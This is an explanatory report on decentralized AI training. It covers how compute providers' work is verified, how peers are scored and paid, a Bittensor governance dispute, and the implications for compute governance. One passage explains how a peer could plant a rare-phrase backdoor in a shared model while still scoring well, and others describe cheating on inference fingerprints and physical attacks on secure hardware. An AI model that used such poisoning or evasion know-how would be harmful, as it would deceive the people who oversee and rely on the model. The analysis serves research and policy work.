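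In honest runs across different GPUs and software, at most 28 of 128 values differed substantially in size. At least 67 differed when the provider secretly altered the prompt, and nearly all differed when it used a different model. The threshold for rejection was 38, so TOPLOC made no mistakes in these tests.

The fingerprint check has more trouble with subtle cheating. A provider that uses 8-bit numbers to save money produces fingerprints close to those of the 16-bit model, and slight fine-tuning is also hard to detect. More seriously, a provider can generate the answer with a small model and then run the large one over it once to produce a valid fingerprint. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect added separate checks on how providers chose their tokens.

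Someone also has to rerun the model, and *VeriLLM* (2025) argues that this brings back a trusted third party. *TensorCommitments* (2026) proposes checking selected layers without rerunning the model.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for a trusted checker. The provider attaches a short proof to its answer, and anyone can verify the proof within seconds without seeing the model's parameters. Producing the proof is hard because it must cover every intermediate value, using arithmetic that AI chips don't do well. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites a time of about 13 minutes to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Proving a fine-tuning step takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself.

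Inference proofs may be getting much faster. Xia and colleagues list a system from a company called Attestable that handles 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100, which is fast enough for a chatbot, though they warn that the systems they list differ in security levels and settings. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) replaces a 388-second proof for a 7-billion-parameter model with a commitment that takes about six milliseconds, but the method relies on the assumption that different computations leave distinguishable traces. No comparable method is in sight for a full training run.

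### Secure hardware and private prompts

Customers may care more about who reads their prompts than about wrong answers. On an ordinary rented machine, the operator can read the prompts, the answers and the model's parameters. A trusted execution environment is a hardware feature that encrypts all of this while the machine is working. The chip also uses a key from its manufacturer to sign a statement of what software it is running, so the customer can check the software.

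Confidential computing slows GPU work only slightly. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a slowdown of 1–3% for well-configured inference and 10–13% for training on eight B200s. They work for a confidential-computing company, and they measured only speed, not whether the protection works.

A chip's hardware protection often fails against someone who can open the machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which the attacker fits a small device between the memory modules and their slots to extract secrets. Such a device can even recover the chip's signing key, and *πCreds* (2026) says this makes the chip's signed statements worthless. The attacks target the CPU's memory, but *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that the GPU's protection depends on the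 CPU's.

Guards and locked doors make these attacks difficult in a data center. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that customers of secure cloud services still have to trust the cloud company to keep attackers away from the hardware. On a home PC, the owner is the likely attacker and can take as long as they need. Secure hardware therefore works well for networks of professional data centers but poorly for networks of gaming PCs.

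### Gauntlet pays for results

Gauntlet, the scoring system behind Covenant-72B, makes no attempt to prove that a peer did the work. It tests whether the peer's update improves the model. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, define the score of an update Δ as the drop in training loss *L* when a validator applies a small part of it, β, to the current model θ:

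score = L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ)

The validator measures this on random data. Scores vary from round to round, so it ranks a few peers against each other each time and keeps a running rating, as in chess. Each peer is also assigned its own data, and if it trained on that data, its update should usually help more there than on random data. A peer that copied another peer's update shows no such advantage, and its rating falls. Rewards grow with the square of the final score, which discourages people from splitting their GPUs among several fake identities.

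In an average round of the Covenant-72B run, Gauntlet accepted 16.9 of the 24.4 active peers. The run could have accepted up to 20, so spare peers alone don't explain the gap, and the checks probably rejected a fair number of updates.

This approach lets peers find better ways to train. In an earlier run with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, loss at first fell faster than in a conventional baseline, perhaps because peers processed more data than the script required. But Lidin and colleagues suggest that peers may also have tuned their settings for an immediate drop in loss, which isn't necessarily best for the finished model. In *Permissionless Scaling*, the blogger thinkingaides objects more generally that peers have reason to score well with the validator whether or not that improves the model.

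Sabotage is a bigger worry. A backdoor that responds to one rare phrase would hardly affect the loss on random data, so an update could plant it and still score well. The main defense is to limit each peer's influence. For Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues rescaled updates relative to their median size, so nobody could dominate the average by sending enormous values. With 17 accepted peers, each then has about 6% of the total. That stops crude attacks, but it does much less against someone who makes small malicious changes every round. The Gauntlet paper acknowledges that some malicious peers may go undetected.

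### Who pays, and who is in charge?

Bittensor, a network of separate contests called subnets, paid Covenant-72B's peers. Each subnet has its own task and token. Validators lock up tokens as a stake and score the contributors, and the network combines their scores to divide newly issued tokens. The number of new tokens a subnet receives depends partly on trading in its own token, so a contributor's income depends on the market as well as on the work.

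Because no customer has to buy anything, a network can fund a model that it gives away, but people can also profit by gaming the scores. In Bittensor's original design, *PoGO* (2025) describes a risk that groups of participants would inflate one another's ratings. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), a study of nearly two years of the network's data, recommends tying rewards more closely to performance.

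The company that ran the subnet, Covenant AI, left Bittensor on April 9, 2026. Its founder, Sam Dare, called the network's governance "decentralization theatre", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Dare said that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves, who co-wrote the Gauntlet paper, effectively controlled the three-person group that approves network upgrades. Dare also accused Steeves of suspending the company's token rewards, taking away its control of its chat channels, shutting down its subnet infrastructure and selling tokens to pressure it. Bittensor's main token, TAO, fell 15% within two hours.

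The next day, Steeves denied suspending the rewards. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that Steeves claimed he had no power to suspend rewards and had sold less than 1% of the amount invested in Dare's teams. Steeves admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts, but did not answer the charge about controlling upgrades. The two accounts of the rewards are partly compatible, since a large holder can reduce a subnet's rewards by selling its token, without any special power.

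BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* reports that other participants restarted the subnet from the open-source code and renamed it Teutonic, which is good evidence that the software didn't depend on one company. Steeves proposed that subnet owners lock up their tokens for months or years to keep control. This would discourage sudden exits but give more power to people who can afford to lock up tokens for that long.

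Teutonic also announced a trillion-parameter run for May 2026. If every peer had to hold a full copy of the model, as with Covenant-72B, each would need about 16 terabytes of GPU memory. That would take eleven servers with eight B200s apiece and cost roughly $550 an hour. The run does not seem to have produced a finished model.

### A model that nobody can take home

Pluralis plans to pay contributors differently, by selling access to the model and sharing the revenue. This only works if contributors can't download the model and run it themselves. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses pipeline parallelism, so that nobody ever has all the layers.

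An attacker could still leave and rejoin under new names, collecting a different piece each time. To prevent this, neighboring participants regularly scramble the connection between their pieces. If one piece ends with a matrix *V* and the next begins with *U*, they pick a random invertible matrix *T* and replace *V* with *VT* and *U* with *T*⁻¹*U*. The model works as before, because the changes cancel out:

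(VT)(T⁻¹U) = VU

After scrambling, an old *V* no longer fits a new *U*. In tests on models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, 10,000 rounds of scrambling left the output almost unchanged, and the method added 1.6% to training time. An attacker who combined mismatched pieces and retrained them needed at least 60% of the tokens required to train from scratch.

The scheme assumes that no group of attackers holds every piece at once. That assumption would have failed in Pluralis's 8-billion-parameter run, because Pluralis had machines on every stage and could have assembled the whole model. Scrambling also can't stop a paying customer from using the model's answers to train a rival. Long and colleagues have not yet shown that such a network can produce a model good enough for customers to pay for, and without paying customers the contributors' shares would be worth little.

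## Could decentralized training reach the frontier, and what would that mean for compute governance?

The usual measure of a training run's size is FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A common rule multiplies the model's parameters by its training tokens and then by six, because each token takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out the gradient. For Covenant-72B, the largest of the decentralized runs described above, this gives:

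6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 1,000 times as much as Covenant-72B. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, eight months before the Covenant-72B paper. If frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year, the largest had reached about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the time of the paper, and the gap was closer to 3,000-fold.

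### How long catching up would take

Epoch AI also found a roughly 1,000-fold gap between decentralized and frontier runs in December 2025. It estimated that decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates, the gap shrinks by a factor of 20 / 5 = 4 each year. Since 4⁵ = 1,024, a 1,000-fold gap would take about five years to close. Epoch AI estimates five and a half years, or mid-2031, probably because it used less rounded figures.

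The answer depends heavily on whether decentralized runs keep growing 20-fold a year. If they grew tenfold, the gap with the frontier would halve each year and take ten years to close. Growth since the estimate has been slower still. By the same rule, Consilience took about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP in 2025, so another 20-fold rise would have required a run of about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2026. Covenant-72B used only 1.7 times as much compute as Consilience, and the later Pluralis and Macrocosmos runs were much smaller. Growth has always come in jumps, so one big run could restore the trend.

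Epoch AI does not consider bandwidth the main obstacle. It calculates that sending smaller updates would have let INTELLECT-1's method train a model eight times larger over the same connections. A model that size also needs about eight times as much data, so the run could use 64 times the computation. Communicating while computing would allow another fourfold increase. Together, these changes would allow a training run of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI expects other techniques to go further, although nobody has tested them all together at scale.

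### Where the machines would come from

Epoch AI doubts whether decentralized networks can gather enough machines, though enough exist in principle. In December 2025 the world had AI chips equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s, and the largest data center held less than 2% of them. According to Epoch AI, most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI. But the owners of this computing power have other customers, and five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) hold about 71% of the world's total.

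Money is an obstacle too. An H100 is rated at about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might achieve 40% of that in training. At that rate, a training run the size of Grok 4's would need about 145,000 H100s for 100 days, which would cost around $950 million at the $2.74 an hour that specialist clouds were charging in October. Synchronizing thousands of copies of a model over the internet would waste computation and raise the cost further. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, estimated that the leading decentralized-training startups had raised about $145 million in total.

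Volunteers could provide some of the machines for free. Folding@home, which simulates proteins on people's home computers, is the largest volunteer computing project so far. At its peak it had about 280,000 GPUs and reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Over 100 days that comes to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to the compute used to train GPT-4. The comparison is generous because Folding@home's computers worked on separate simulations and never had to synchronize a shared model.

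Epoch AI's more optimistic comparison is Bitcoin, which shows how much equipment people will buy when a network pays them. Bitcoin's mining machines and their facilities are worth about $30 billion. Those machines can't train AI, but the same money would buy a one-gigawatt AI data center, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The $30 billion is less than the $35 billion Epoch AI estimates for a single site, Anthropic and Amazon's data center in New Carlisle. By November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* was describing another site, SpaceX's Colossus 2, as the world's largest.

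From these two cases, Epoch AI concludes that decentralized networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger and, by training for longer, support runs 50 to 5,000 times larger. It says this leaves room for three to six more years of rapid growth. But at 20-fold a year, even a 5,000-fold increase would take only 2.8 years. Frontier runs would grow almost 100-fold in that time, so they would still be about 20 times larger than decentralized runs when the networks ran out of machines. Epoch AI's conclusion that the networks won't catch up this decade therefore seems likely to hold, and may even overstate their prospects.

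### Large companies can use the same methods

Better training methods would help decentralized networks, but they also help frontier companies. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training finished more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. In tests with Gemma 4 models, those trained with this method averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training. Google can also combine two generations of its chips in one run, which lets it use older hardware, an advantage that decentralized networks advertise.

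Companies with fast private links can train across distant data centers without synchronizing less often. Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs, first in one data center and then split between Chicago and northern Virginia, about 1,000 kilometers apart. Each site combined its own GPUs' gradients before exchanging the result with the other, which kept most of the traffic off the long link. Training across the two sites ran at over 96% of the single-site speed.

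Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical network of 23 data centers near existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, connected in a ring by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Together they would draw 10 gigawatts and could complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 100 times the size of Grok 4's, in about 100 days. The sites would process a batch of data about every five seconds and exchange full gradients for a model with 72 trillion parameters in 0.22 seconds. Even if computing paused during every exchange, the run would take at most five days longer.

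The links would have to carry six petabits per second, 100 million times as much as a typical home upload. Yet the network would cost only about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. The servers would cost another $150 billion, so a company that could afford them could easily afford the network.

Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses, because they are simpler to run, and to spread out mainly when they can't get enough power in one place. OpenAI has already trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. Multi-site training could let the largest companies keep growing when local power runs short, and so widen their lead over decentralized networks.

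### Why the rules depend on computing power

Large training runs need scarce chips, big buildings and a lot of electricity, so governments can track them more easily than ideas or copies of data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons for compute governance, which means overseeing AI through the chips and computing power it needs: outsiders can detect large runs, governments can restrict who gets the chips, and FLOP gives a rough measure of what a model may be able to do.

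The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order also required companies to report very large training runs and computing clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari points out that these rules rely on companies to report their own totals and no government has an independent technical way to check them.

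| Run or threshold | FLOP | Relative to Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | 0.13 |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1 |
| EU threshold | 10²⁵ | 21 |
| Folding@home's peak for 100 days | 2 × 10²⁵ | 44 |
| California threshold | 10²⁶ | 210 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,050 |
| Data center worth as much as Bitcoin's equipment | 3 × 10²⁷ | 6,300 |
| Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt network | 5 × 10²⁸ | 105,000 |

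A decentralized run could cross the EU's compute threshold long before it reached the frontier. Covenant-72B used about 21 times less compute than the threshold, a gap that decentralized training would close in about a year at the growth rate Epoch AI estimated. A run above the threshold would not automatically be beyond the law's reach. A named company organized each of the large runs so far and published the results, so a regulator would know whom to contact.

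### What could become harder to control

Kryś and colleagues find that no training network is fully decentralized yet, but they worry that later ones might have no company in charge. Some developers want to build such a network. If a dangerous model is running in a few large data centers, a government can order the owners to shut it down. Even when a model's parameters are public, serving it to many people takes specialized hardware that most people can't afford. A network that could train and run models without a central operator would remove that point of control.

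Kryś and colleagues also expect powerful models to spread to more people. This would matter most if the companies that now publish open models stopped doing so, because groups that pool their machines could still make their own. Training that builds on an existing model is the easiest step to split across machines because it needs less communication between them. Kryś and colleagues suggest asking how much risk decentralized models add to what is already available, rather than assuming that wider access is bad. They think governments may not need to intervene if those models stay well behind the frontier and defenses improve.

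Kryś and colleagues argue that export controls on chips would still matter, because low-communication training changes where the computing happens but not how much computing a model needs. Covenant-72B supports their argument, since its peers could be far apart but still needed Nvidia's B200s, which are among the most advanced chips on the market. Kryś and colleagues also suggest extending the controls to memory speed and the equipment that connects chips inside a server.

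### How urgent is it?

Compute-governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz think fears about decentralized training are overstated. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they argue that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power for frontier training, however many sites they divide it among. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers already know who rents large amounts of computing power from them. Large data centers and the cables connecting them are also hard to build in secret.

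The argument about cables looks weaker after Google's run, which used the kind of links data centers already have. The argument about ownership has held up better, since the five largest owners' share of AI computing power rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Transformer adds that reinforcement learning could change the prospects for decentralized training because it needs less communication between machines. Reinforcement learning has since become a more important part of training.

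In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still stop frontier AI development if they later decided it was too dangerous. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. He lists better distributed training among the developments that could take away the option to stop, and judges that this advance would be difficult to reverse. Ansari warns that if such training keeps scaling, large runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

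Barnett's stronger point is that the computation needed to train a dangerous model keeps falling. The estimates he cites range from a threefold to a 60-fold drop each year. Even at the low end, a run the size of Covenant-72B would in two years achieve what takes nine times as much computation today. Decentralized training might therefore produce a dangerous model without ever catching up with the largest companies. But the same progress helps anyone with a modest cluster, so decentralized networks would be only a small part of the problem.

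A register of large clusters may therefore not account for every large training run. Kryś and colleagues recommend checking the identity of customers who rent a lot of computing power and better monitoring of how they use it. Transformer suggests having cloud providers share information through a government program. These steps are the easiest because the providers already collect much of the data for billing.

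Barnett's proposals go much further:

- Governments would track existing chips and require new ones to report their location.
- They would lower the size at which a cluster needs monitoring, or limit how much memory an unmonitored cluster could have.
- Internet providers or intelligence agencies would look for signs of hidden training.
- Under an international agreement to halt frontier development, states would also restrict research that advances distributed training.

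Tracking chips would be useful for enforcing export controls whether or not decentralized training takes off. The case for restricting research is much weaker today, since Google uses the same research to keep training going when chips fail. The hardware would also be slow to arrive. Ansari cites an estimate that building meters into chips would take 18 months to four years, and getting enough of those chips into use would take another four years.

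Barnett also wants governments to discourage direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and steer those buyers toward renting from large clouds. This would make chips easier to count, but small owners are the people that operators of decentralized networks hope to recruit.

### The case for sharing computing power

Supporters of decentralized AI see that proposal as dangerous. Five companies already own most of the world's AI computing power, and a licensing system could give them and a few governments the final say over who may build advanced AI. Such powers could be abused and would be hard to take back. Companies that publish open models today can stop whenever they like. If people know how to train a good model together, they have an alternative, and its existence alone may keep the large companies more open.

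Some of the practical arguments come from people who also take the risks seriously. Kryś and colleagues note that decentralized training could use private data, such as conversations or recordings from cars, without requiring the owners to hand it over. Countries could cooperate on a model while keeping their data within their borders. Ansari warns that if chips could be disabled remotely, the few countries that control chip production would gain power over everyone else.

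Jake Brukhman, founder of the crypto investment firm CoinFund, is among the investors who see shared training as a check on concentrated power. CoinFund has invested in Prime Intellect, Pluralis and Gensyn, so it profits if the idea succeeds. The argument may still be right, but this financial interest is a reason to look closely at how much power the networks actually distribute.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made a broader case in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, which proposed a program called d/acc to speed up defensive and decentralized technology. He fears that AI could escape human control, and also that it could let a small group dominate everyone else. Buterin has a financial interest in crypto too, though d/acc also covers areas such as vaccines and cybersecurity.

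Yet Buterin himself is open to limits on computing power. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he prefers to start by making people legally liable for harm done by AI. If that proved too weak, he would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. One way would be to build industrial AI chips that need weekly approval from three international bodies to keep running. The approval would cover all the chips at once, so nobody could use it to switch off only their rivals. This power would be much stronger than any that current law provides, and Buterin's support for it shows that people who want to disperse control of AI can also want a way to stop it.

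Open participation has dispersed little power so far. The 70 or more peers in the Covenant-72B run each needed a server that costs about $36,000 a month to rent, which most people can't afford. The peers also didn't choose the training data or decide what the model was for.

Pluralis lets people join with cheaper machines, but under its plan they couldn't take the finished model elsewhere if they disliked how the network was run. Anyone can download Covenant-72B, and publishing its parameters did more to spread power than letting strangers help train it. Meta had already published the parameters of LLaMA-2-70B, which it trained on its own machines.
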